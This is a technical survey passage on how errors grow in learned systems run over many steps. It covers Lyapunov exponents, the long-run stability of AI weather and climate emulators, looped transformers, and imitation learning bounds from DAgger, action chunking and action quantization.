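When nobody can prove contraction, it is still possible to measure whether nearby trajectories approach each other. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which a tiny gap grows per step. If v is the initial gap and J(1), …, J(t) are the Jacobians along the trajectory, it is the limit, for almost every v, of

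(1/t)·log(length of J(t)···J(1)·v / length of v)

A negative Lyapunov exponent means that nearby trajectories merge, and a positive one means that they separate exponentially. A system has one exponent for each dimension of its state, and together they make up its Lyapunov spectrum.

Multiplying the Jacobians directly works poorly because the numbers soon become too large or too small for a computer, and almost all gaps turn toward the fastest-growing direction. The standard algorithm instead follows a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1. After each step, it makes the vectors perpendicular again, records their lengths, and resets those lengths to 1. Each exponent is the average of the logarithms of one vector's recorded lengths. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) starts averaging only after a warm-up period, to reduce the influence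 of the starting state.

Exponents can separate cases that simpler measures confuse. One of the earlier examples applied the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) at every step, and another alternated it with its transpose:

| System | Average log of the operator norm | Log of each Jacobian's spectral radius | Largest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same matrix every step | 1.64 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
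| Matrix and transpose alternate | 1.64 | −0.105 | 1.64 |

The average in the second column is always an upper bound on the largest exponent, but it can be far too high. Jones found that a bound of this kind did not locate the measured boundary of chaos in the language-model loop.

Lyapunov exponents are computed from the same Jacobian products that carry gradients backward, so they also indicate how far a training signal can travel. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) controls these exponents before and during training, which improved results on a task with a delay of 70 steps.

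However, negative exponents do not prove that all trajectories merge. The latching neuron has an exponent of about −1.8 at both resting states, yet copies on opposite sides never merge.

Measurements are also limited to the inputs in the sample. In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020), each spectrum is an average over 10 input sequences of 100 steps. Suppose a network multiplies gaps by 0.9 at ordinary tokens and by 3 at a token that makes up one in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of missing that token. Even if the sample included the token at its true frequency, the exponent would be about −0.104, which suggests stability, yet a text that repeated the token 20 times in a row would magnify a small gap 3.5 billion times. Contraction proofs rule this out because they cover every permitted input.

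### Targets that are chaotic themselves

Separation between nearby trajectories, a defect in the cases so far, is required in a simulator of a chaotic system. The Lorenz system, a set of three equations derived from a simple model of heated air, has a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.906 per unit of time at its standard settings. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 in about 15 time units, and making the initial error 1,000 times smaller delays this by less than 8 units. A learned simulator that provably contracted would be a wrong model of this system because its nearby trajectories would converge.

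*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) compares the largest Lyapunov exponent of a learned simulator with that of the true Lorenz equations. The two exponents have the same sign at all ten settings tested, including two where the system comes to rest, but their values differ by up to a few tenths.

A system's long-run statistics can be predictable even if its trajectories are not. Under the rule x(t+1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ between two trajectories typically grows to about the full range of x after about 33 steps. Yet the long-run average of x is 0.5 from almost any start between 0 and 1. Climate is a similar long-run property of the weather.

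A small one-step error does not guarantee the right statistics, though. If a learned model replaces the 4 in this rule with 3.84, its one-step predictions are off by at most 0.04. Yet almost every run ends in a cycle of three values, 0.15, 0.49 and 0.96. Their average is 0.53, so comparing only averages would barely reveal that the chaos had disappeared.

### Weather models that run for years

AI weather models have become better than conventional ones at standard forecasts of up to 15 days. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight of them for two years, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The table gives the day on which near-surface temperature began to grow without limit and the day on which it lost its normal seasonal pattern:

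| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | none in 730 days | none in 730 days |
| Pangu-Weather | none in 730 days | 126 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 |

Pangu-Weather stayed bounded but settled into a state that no longer changed with time. Lehmann and colleagues suspect this is because it receives no information about the date. When they started Aurora and AIFS with January weather but a June date, both models moved to June conditions within days. Their seasons thus depend largely on the date supplied at every step, so the models don't have to retain the season from earlier steps.

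One-step accuracy was a poor predictor of performance in these long runs. Removing certain shortcut connections from a small version of Aurora raised its one-step loss by only 11%, but the model stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle after as little as 8 days.

Aurora and SFNO also treat small disturbances differently from the real atmosphere, which is chaotic, so small differences should grow. When Lehmann and colleagues added noise to the starting weather, the runs with and without noise first moved closer together, then separated over about ten days. The models thus remove noise at first, which helps keep them stable.

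Models built for climate can run much longer. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, ran a model with daily steps for 1,000 years, or about 365,000 steps. The trend in the average amount of water in the atmosphere was below 0.05 millimeters per 1,000 years, about 0.2% of the total. All four versions, trained from different random starting weights, were stable. But these runs repeated the same yearly cycle of sea temperatures and sea ice, so the slowest parts of the climate system could not drift. Stability can also depend on a run's starting conditions. According to *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026), only 22 of 37 runs of NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks, stayed stable for 40 years.

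These results are measurements, but *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) provides a proof for one kind of random simulator, using a Foster–Lyapunov condition. A common form of this condition requires the average next value of V to be at most (1 − κ)·V + v, much like the earlier inequality for bounded disturbances. V then stays bounded on average, though individual trajectories can still separate. According to the paper, however, stability and accurate long-run statistics are not sufficient for physically meaningful behavior.

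Over 15-day forecasts, for example, the spread among the 1,000-year model's random runs matched its error to within 4% from the third day on. Over decades, the model underestimated how much global temperature varies from year to year. McGibbon and colleagues also repeated its runs from 1940 onward with observed sea temperatures but with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level. The warming trend for 1980 to 2019 fell to about half the observed trend. They consider this drop physically implausible, because a warming ocean should still warm the land, and conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting the warming.

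## Models that repeat one block: a test of the theory on transformers

Looped transformers fit the assumptions of stability theory better than most language models do. Before producing each token, a looped transformer passes its hidden state through the same block of layers several times. The text and the number of dimensions in the state don't change during these passes, so it makes sense to ask whether the state stays bounded, whether it settles, and whether the answer is right if it does.

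Developers loop a block mainly to get more computation out of the same number of weights. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, describes a comparison in which a model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on math word problems, while one with 24 separate layers scored 29.3. The looped model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A looped model can also run extra passes when a problem is hard. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the looped model Huginn scores 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. But Huginn's developers varied the number of passes in training, and Le and colleagues point out that such gains count as extrapolation only if the extra passes go beyond the training range.

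### How the state grows

A simple form of the loop is

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + f(h(t), e)

h(t) holds the hidden vectors of all tokens after t passes, and e is the encoded text, which the model receives at every pass. f is the block's nonlinear contribution. A is a diagonal matrix that sets how much of each channel (component of the hidden vectors) carries over to the next pass. An ordinary transformer layer adds its output to its input, which corresponds to A = 1.

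With A = 1, nothing removes old contributions. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is worse in a loop than in a deep network. At the start of training, different layers push the state in unrelated directions, so the total push from N layers grows like √N. A repeated layer pushes in similar directions each time, so its total grows like N. After 64 passes, the total is 64 times the size of one push, compared with 8 times for 64 different layers. *Loop-μP* multiplies each push by 1/N, and *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar factor to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters at 9 passes. However, the factor depends on the planned number of passes, so a model scaled for 8 passes and run for 80 could accumulate ten times as much as it would over 8.

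Without such measures, training itself can fail. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained plain looped models with 318 million parameters. Perplexity was 43 for the model trained with 3 passes, 51 with 6 and 3,872 with 9.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, constrain A instead. Each diagonal entry is

e^(−Δ·exp(w))

where w is a trained number, Δ is a positive step size, and the e at the front is the mathematical constant. The exponent is always negative, so every entry lies between 0 and 1, as in Mamba. They tried five learning rates. The unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalization at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five. The runs that diverged had learned an A with a spectral radius of 1 or more.

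This is good evidence that the constraint helps, but the stability argument is incomplete. It covers only the linear part, which settles whenever the entries of A are below 1. It omits f, which contains all the attention and most of the computation.

### A resting state that the model may never reach

Buehlmaier fills part of this gap for a small variant of Parcae. Every path through f includes a layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The output of f therefore never exceeds some length B, whatever the state. If ρ is the largest entry of A, then

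length of h(t+1) ≤ ρ·(length of h(t)) + B

This has the same form as the earlier error recursion, so in the long run the state stays within about B/(1 − ρ) of zero.

The map also sends the ball of radius B/(1 − ρ) into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map that does this leaves at least one point fixed, so a resting state exists. But the theorem doesn't show that the model reaches it. The earlier 45-degree rotation also maps a disc into itself and leaves the center fixed, yet every other state circles forever.

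To find out what happens in practice, Buehlmaier ran blocks with random, untrained weights, 32 channels and 16 tokens. All channels had the same value of A, called the carry. In every network that settled, a single pass could still magnify some disturbances, on average by up to 1.88 times at a carry of 0.3 and 1.07 times at 0.9. Yet the spectral radius at the resting state was always below 1, so small disturbances eventually died out. The distance between the spectral radius and 1 is the spectral margin:

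| Carry | Mean spectral radius | Spectral margin | Passes to halve a disturbance | Networks not settled after 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 6 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 13 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 26 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 57 | 2 of 10 |

The halving times follow from the mean spectral radius and do not include the effect of any growth in the first few passes. The networks in the last column stayed on bounded orbits, as the proof requires. They may settle later, but 20,000 passes is far more than any language model runs.

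Part of the link between carry and margin is exact. If we add the same number to every channel of one token, layer normalization subtracts it, so f does not change. A multiplies the added number by the carry, and nothing else changes it. The carry is therefore an eigenvalue of the loop, and the margin cannot exceed 1 minus the carry. The measured margins are well below this limit, so other directions settle even more slowly.

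Wider networks had smaller margins at high carry. With a carry of 0.9 and 100 networks per width, the mean margin fell from 0.021 at 32 channels to 0.0056 at 256, and the share of networks that kept circling rose from 17% to 29%. At a carry of 0.3, the margin stayed near 0.10 up to 256 channels. These results come from untrained blocks, so they can't be extrapolated to large language models, which have thousands of channels. But at a margin of 0.0056, a disturbance takes about 120 passes to halve, while Ouro normally runs 4 passes and Huginn up to about 32. Over so few passes, a proof of eventual decay has little practical value, and growth in the first passes matters more.

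### The right answer in passing

Buehlmaier's trained model, which copies a symbol across six filler positions, settles more reliably than the untrained network but gives the right answer only near its training depth of 8 passes. This is partly because each position can attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol moves at most one position per pass. It needs seven passes to arrive, and with fewer the model can only guess.

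The model's failure after ten or twelve passes is harder to explain, since it receives the text, including the symbol, again on each pass. After 8 passes, the state is still far from settled. On two test inputs, the spectral radius at that point was 1.24 and 1.66, and the state needed about 60 more passes to settle. The output layer was trained on this changing state, not on the settled one. Buehlmaier notes that a separately trained output layer might still recover the symbol from the settled state. If so, the loop keeps the information and only the readout fails.

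The constraint on A did little to help models learn this task at a fixed depth. Models with the carry frozen at 0.5, 0.02 or 0 learned it as well as a model that learned its carry. But when the number of passes varied between 7 and 16 in training, models with the carry frozen at 0.02 or 0 stayed at chance, while a model with a learned carry scored 94% in one run and 66% in another.

These experiments are tiny. The trained models have at most 32 channels and four attention heads, there are only 14 possible symbols, and all the computing took hours on a laptop. The spectral measurements after training come from one model. But larger models also do best near their training depth. Fu and colleagues trained a modified looped transformer with 318 million parameters at several depths, and each version did best at exactly the number of passes it was trained with. The 9-pass version became much worse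 at 12 passes. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Prairie and colleagues found that Parcae, which was trained with varying depths, does not collapse in this way, but its gains level off near the average number of passes in training.

A bounded state may not converge, a state that converges may not give a correct answer, and a correct answer may come from a state that isn't bounded. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained small models to add four-digit numbers in 4 passes. When they normalized only the input to each layer's computation, the models were accurate at first, but their states kept growing and their accuracy later collapsed. When they normalized the state itself after each update, the state stayed bounded but settled on poor answers.

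The state can also grow while the training loss stays low. In one of Buehlmaier's runs without a constraint, the carry reached 1.84 and the state grew to a length of 9,570, but the loss stayed finite because the model normalizes its final state before using it to compute the output. Developers therefore have to measure the length of the state, how much it changes from one pass to the next, and the accuracy at each number of passes.

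### Proofs that need contraction

Contraction would answer both of the first two questions. The text stays constant during the passes, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, every run of a contracting loop converges to the same resting state. Contraction makes a model forget its starting state, but this matters less for a looped transformer than for a model that reads a text once, because the looped transformer receives the text again at every pass.

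But the condition is often much stricter than necessary. Buehlmaier tested it on a loop with eight channels, a carry of 0.368 and f = tanh(g·W·h + e), where W is a random matrix with an operator norm of 5.39. The theorem requires 0.368 + 5.39·g < 1, so it guarantees convergence only for g below 0.117. In the experiment, the loop settled at g = 0.25 and kept moving at g = 0.30. The theorem assumes that tanh always has its steepest slope, 1, but the slopes near the resting state were smaller.

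For the transformer blocks, the same calculation failed at every uniform carry tested, with bounds from about 1.9 down to 1.07. Most of these networks still settled, but a few did not, so failing the condition does not distinguish the networks that settle from those that don't. Where the spectral radius is below 1, a contraction metric exists near the resting state, but covering a larger region would require a separate search for each network.

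Yang and colleagues rely on a weaker condition. Their method, STARS, varies the number of passes in training and penalizes the loop's spectral radius. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy falls 20.5% from its peak after 8 passes. With STARS it falls 8.3%, from a higher peak. This is a real improvement, but the theorem they cite concerns the spectral radius at a resting state and guarantees convergence only from nearby. STARS computes the penalty at whatever state the model has reached. It also estimates the spectral radius with a single step of power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the Jacobian once. If repeated multiplication by a matrix stretches vectors before shrinking them, one step can give a very misleading estimate. The remaining 8.3% drop also suggests that training did not fully meet the theorem's condition.

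### Twelve thousand passes on a Sudoku

The longest useful runs so far come from a puzzle solver called InfiLoop, which Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. It has 7 million parameters and applies a two-layer block in two nested loops. They tested it on mazes, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and hard Sudokus, but studied very long runs only on the Sudokus.

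In an ordinary looped model, the block's output z(t) simply becomes the next state. InfiLoop moves only part of the way toward it:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(z(t) − h(t−1))

The step size γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a learned score for the new output. A high score relative to earlier outputs gives a large step.

Even a fixed γ can stabilize a loop that overshoots, because it makes each step smaller, but it can't stop steady growth. Suppose the block outputs z = −1.5·h, so that plain looping overshoots zero by more each time. With γ = 0.56, each pass multiplies the state by 0.44 − 0.84 = −0.4, and the state shrinks toward zero. If the block outputs z = 1.5·h instead, the factor is 0.44 + 0.84 = 1.28, and the state still diverges.

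Training used 252 applications of the block per puzzle, in 12 segments. The model had to give an answer after each segment, and gradients went back through only the last 7 applications of a segment. On 32,768 test puzzles, with inner loops twice as long as in training, it solved:

| Block applications | Multiple of training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 468 | 1.9 | 86.5% |
| 936 | 3.7 | 90.9% |
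| 1,872 | 7.4 | 92.4% |
| 12,480 | 49.5 | 92.74% |

The "tens of thousands" in the paper's title refers to layers, and each application of the block has two. Most of the benefit comes early. The last row uses almost seven times as much computation as the one before and gains about 0.3 percentage points. Still, the model ran for 50 times its training length without getting worse, which none of the looped language models above has done.

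Li and colleagues compared InfiLoop with TRM, a similar model that passes each output on unchanged. TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2%, then fell to 58.1% by 936 applications of the block. Of the puzzles both models had solved, TRM lost the correct answer to 19.7% within 36 further rounds of the outer loop, while InfiLoop lost none. But a retrained TRM reached 83.65% at 12,480 applications, so plain looping doesn't always do this badly. FPRM, which uses damped updates and stops when its state has converged, reached 91.63%, about one point less than InfiLoop.

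They also disturbed the state in mid-run. In TRM, a disturbance of 0.01% grew to roughly the size of the state within 12 rounds, more than doubling each round on average, as in a chaotic system. Disturbances of up to 30% did not make InfiLoop lose any solved puzzles over the next 36 rounds.

Requiring an answer after every segment probably helps, because a solved board then has to stay solved. Buehlmaier's copying model was scored only on its answer after pass 8, so its training did not reward keeping a correct answer. But TRM's training also scores repeated answers, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The learned score matters too. At 936 applications, the model with it solved 90.9% of the puzzles, while a version trained without it, which averages outputs with fixed weights, solved 84.1%.

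These results do not prove stability. The update rule guarantees that the state is never longer than the longest output so far, but this bounds the state only if the outputs stay bounded, which Li and colleagues do not prove. The evidence for convergence is also only empirical, and the state still changes by about 0.3% per round after a puzzle is solved. The evidence for correctness is much stronger, although 7% of the puzzles remain unsolved after 12,480 applications. The learned score can help identify these failures, since its median is 7.25 for fully correct boards and 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells. The score is hardly needed for this in Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished board against the rules.

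## Error accumulation when a learned policy acts on the world

Unlike a looped transformer, which changes only its own state, a robot or software agent also changes the world, and its next inputs come from that changed world. Developers often start training such systems by imitation. They record an expert at work and train a policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to predict what the expert did. Researchers call this behavior cloning when it is plain supervised learning on the recordings. Teacher forcing is a special case in which the expert is the author of a text and each action is a token.

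A policy trained on recordings of an expert learns only from states that the expert reached. When the policy acts by itself, its mistakes lead to states outside its training data, where it may make more mistakes. For example, a careful driver's recordings rarely include the view from a car that has drifted toward the edge of the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the run.

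### From T²ε to Tε

Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the expert's states. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε(t), the error rate on the expert's states at that step. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, so the expected extra cost is at most

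ε(1)·T + ε(2)·(T − 1) + … + ε(T)·1 ≤ T·(ε(1) + … + ε(T)) = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 of the 100 steps. A policy can lose this much on average if it can err only on the first step, with a 10% chance of ruining the whole run. If the errors are spread evenly, the worst case is an average loss of about 5 steps. In both cases, about 90% of runs contain no mistakes, and all the loss comes from the rest. At T = 1,000, the bound reaches 1,000 steps and is no longer useful, because no run can lose more steps than it has.

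Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the loss really does grow this way. Their formula fits a model that has to output 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on by reversing the previous output, and fails to reverse it with probability ε. If the model always reads the correct previous output, it makes Tε mistakes on average. If it reads its own, one slip puts it out of step, and every output is wrong until it slips again. The expected number of mistakes is then

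T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001:

| Steps T | Mistakes with correct history | Mistakes with its own history | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

A developer who tests this model only on correct histories would measure 99.9% accuracy at every length.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, collects training data from the states the policy itself reaches:

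1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

The error rate ε now refers to the policy's own states, which allows a better bound. Let the policy act for some number of steps and the expert finish the run. Giving the policy one more step changes the cost only if it picks a different action there, and then by at most u, the largest amount that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterward. Adding up all T steps gives

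extra cost ≤ u·T·ε

With u = 1, the bound at T = 100 is 0.1 steps instead of 10. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. So asking the expert helps only when the expert could recover from the mistake.

The two values of ε may also differ. DAgger guarantees that after roughly u·T rounds, one of its policies has nearly as low an error rate on the states it visits as the best single policy has on all the data collected. If the states the policy visits are harder than the expert's, that error rate may be well above 0.001.

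### When length stops mattering

For sequences of tokens, there is a bound that doesn't depend on length at all. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. Suppose that the true distribution of sequences is one of N candidate models and that training uses n complete sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's distribution of whole sequences differs from the true one by a squared Hellinger distance of at most

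2·log(N/δ)/n

The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If we score each sequence between 0 and 1, the model's average score is lower than the true distribution's by at most this distance. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a million sequences and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 3.7 percentage points, whether the sequences have 100 tokens or 10,000.

This is consistent with the T²ε bound. The result limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in a sequence, so for a fixed number of sequences, the error rate per token has to fall as the sequences get longer. If that rate, ε, falls as 1/T, T²ε grows only linearly with T.

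However, the bound assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, and no language model can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no candidate is exactly right, training with the logarithmic loss can select one whose squared distance is about T times that of the best candidate. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, the selected candidate's can be on the order of 0.1 at 1,000 tokens. They also prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including those of interactive methods like DAgger, can avoid a factor proportional to T in the worst case. A method that compares whole sequences avoids this factor but takes an impractical amount of computation.

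### Two worlds with the same demonstrations

In all these bounds, an action is correct only if it matches the expert's exactly, which is reasonable for tokens. But a learned steering angle almost never matches exactly, so ε is 1 and the T²ε bound is vacuous from the start. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that small errors in continuous actions can have large effects even when the system is stable.

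Their proof rests on a pair of linear systems. For one choice of their parameter, the state has two components, x and y, the actions are u and v, and the systems are:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Both worlds are stable without control, with spectral radii of 0.9 and 0.95. Each is also stable under its own expert, which brings x to zero in one step while y shrinks by 40% per step.

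Now suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.3y and v = 0, and x stays at zero, so the recordings from the two worlds are identical. A linear policy that copies them has the form u = a·x − 0.3y, but the recordings don't determine a. Each step multiplies x by 1.2 + a in world A and by a − 0.95 in world B. Errors shrink in world A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in world B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so the policy is unstable in at least one world for every a. Even at the best compromise, a = −0.125, errors grow by 7.5% per step, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 96 steps.

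Copying a good expert can destabilize a system that is stable when left alone. In world A, a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back. The expert's −0.3y term cancels this pull, and the expert responds directly to x instead. The policy copies the cancellation, but the recordings contain no information about the expert's response to x.

The instability also needs an initial error that pushes x away from zero. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert's action depends on the state in a complicated way and takes the system exactly to zero. The policy gets this action slightly wrong, which leaves the system at a small nonzero x. The same calculation then applies, because any smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero. Training could avoid the instability by making the policy respond to y differently from the expert, but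 that causes an error that more data does not reduce.

The theorem covers "simple" policies, which are smooth, depend only on the current state, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. For some family of stable systems with smooth, deterministic experts, a learner can reach a small error ε on the expert's states. But whatever learning method produces a simple policy from the recordings, in at least one of the systems its error when it acts is at least a constant times

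1.05^T·ε

up to a cap that depends on the smoothness of the policy. The factor is about 131 at T = 100 and 17,000 at T = 200. If the systems may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^T, and no policy of any kind can avoid it, provided the state has enough dimensions.

### Why the expert's stability does not carry over

The expert's loop in these examples is incrementally stable, so any disturbance to the expert's actions has a limited and fading effect. We can always describe the policy's action as the expert's action plus a disturbance. But this disturbance depends on the state, and it can grow as the policy moves away from the expert's path. Suppose the expert's loop multiplies a gap by at most ρ per step, the policy's error on the path is at most ε, and this error increases by at most L for each unit of distance from the path. If an error in the action shifts the next state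 by at most the same amount, then

gap(t+1) ≤ (ρ + L)·gap(t) + ε

This is the earlier error recursion with λ = ρ + L. Training on the recordings reduces ε but not necessarily L. In both worlds, ρ is zero for errors in x, which is the best possible value, but L is at least 1.075 in one of them.

Simchowitz and colleagues found the same gap between training and use in experiments on their construction. During training, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in actual runs rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable without control and errors from random actions don't build up.

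This is a worst case built so that the demonstrations leave out the one thing the policy needs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavior cloning works if the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction, and its error then grows only linearly in T. But measurements on learned policies suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) followed the effects of action errors from individual states and found few states that could confidently be called stable. Where the rate could be determined, errors commonly grew. They grew at first and later leveled off, so the measured rate depended on the number of steps.

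### Acting without looking

The theorem for stable systems covers only simple policies. A policy that is not simple could alternate between a = −1.2 and a = 0.95. In each of the two worlds, one of these values brings x to zero, so the error disappears within two steps after growing at most 2.15-fold. A policy with memory could also identify which world it is in from how x changes over one step.

A more practical option is action chunking, in which the policy looks at the state once, plans several actions, and carries them all out before looking again. Robot developers already use it widely. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that with long enough chunks, the error of a run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The proof mainly requires that the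 real system is stable without feedback and that the policy would stabilize the system it was planned for, even if that system isn't the real one.

The two worlds show why this works. Suppose a policy plans for world B, with a = 0.95, but acts in world A. If it looks at every step, it multiplies x by 2.15 each time. With chunks, it makes this mistake once per chunk. It expects x to be zero afterward and plans no further response to it, so world A's own stability can shrink the error until the next look:

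| Steps per chunk | Effect on an error in x after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | grows 2 × 10³³-fold |
| 10 | grows 56,000-fold |
| 20 | grows 23-fold |
| 50 | shrinks to 3% |

In this example, chunks of 30 steps or more are enough. In general, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. The policy has to carry out the whole chunk, since planning 50 actions and executing only the first before observing again gives no protection against error accumulation.

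Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, using 100 demonstrations. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions the policy predicted mattered much less. The arm's low-level controller tracks position commands, so the system the policy acts on is stable. A simulated running cheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt its performance.

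Researchers disagree about why chunking helps. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a common argument is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests this with "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older state. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy but did about as well as chunked ones. This result is good evidence against the argument but fits the stability explanation, because a delay, like chunking, weakens the immediate feedback between error and action.

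The same paper proves that without a stability assumption, the error of a policy that acts in chunks of k steps can still grow like (k+1)^(T/k). For T = 100, that is about 10³⁰ with k = 1, 3 × 10¹⁰ with k = 10 and 2,600 with k = 50. Chunking therefore slows the growth in this setting but does not stop it. A robot that acts without looking also can't react to a person who steps in front of it, and the bounds on imitation error do not include this risk.

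### Showing the policy how to recover

If the system is unstable without feedback, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions the expert executes, but record the actions the expert intended. In the two worlds, the noise would move x away from zero, and the recordings would then contain the expert's response to x, which distinguishes the worlds. The noise also moves the system most in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the demonstrations automatically explore those directions.

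They prove that the squared error of a run is then at most on the order of

T·(squared training error)/σ²

where σ is the size of the noise. The expert must stabilize the system, and the system, the expert and the policy must all be smooth, which also limits how large σ can be. About half of the demonstrations should be free of noise. With only noisy ones, an error on the order of σ⁴ can remain however many demonstrations there are.

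On the simulated cheetah, adding noise of about 0.4 to each action component, on a scale from −1 to 1, improved the policy when the recordings contained the intended actions. Recording the noisy actions instead ruined the policy. With enough noise, the method did about as well as DAgger, even though the method collects all its data before training. This suggests that much of DAgger's benefit comes from covering states near the expert's path rather than from querying the expert repeatedly. But DAgger may have an advantage when the policy can observe only part of the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies such tasks, and DAgger did best on all of them.

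Constraining the policy to be stable is the most direct remedy, but it requires a model of the system. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the policy's own loop is incrementally stable with constants C and ρ, and the policy magnifies differences between states by at most L, the extra cost is at most

C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the training error. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is 30 for a run of any length. Someone who knows the dynamics can therefore search only among policies that stabilize them, though the search may take too much computation. Without that knowledge, the constraint doesn't help in the two worlds, because no linear policy that copies the demonstrations is stable in both.

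### Tokens with physical or lasting effects

Many recent robot policies are transformers that output actions as tokens, each of which stands for a range of continuous values. This makes exact imitation possible again, at least of the tokens. But the robot carries out a representative value from the range instead of the expert's action, and more data doesn't remove this rounding error. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the total loss, up to constants, by

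T·√(log N/n) + T²·ε_q

where ε_q is the rounding error, and N and n are the numbers of candidate policies and demonstrations. The bound assumes that the system is incrementally stable and that the policy's token probabilities change smoothly with the state. If an action between −1 and 1 is split into 256 equal ranges, for example, ε_q is about 0.004. Leaving out the constants, the rounding term alone makes the bound empty at about 256 steps. A robot that acts ten times a second gets there in 26 seconds.

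How developers divide the actions into ranges also matters. Fixed, equal ranges have the same small rounding error everywhere. Some developers instead train the tokens to fit the expert's actions, which can make the average rounding error on the demonstrations equally small. But Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which a policy with such tokens loses a constant amount at every step, even with unlimited data. When the policy is slightly off the expert's path, its actions fall into ranges whose representative values are far from those actions.

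Cao and Xie can reduce the rounding term to T·ε_q by running the policy in a learned simulation and carrying out the resulting actions without observing the real system. Like chunking, this method relies on the real system's stability, and the simulation must also be accurate over the whole run. They suggest using the method only over short stretches.

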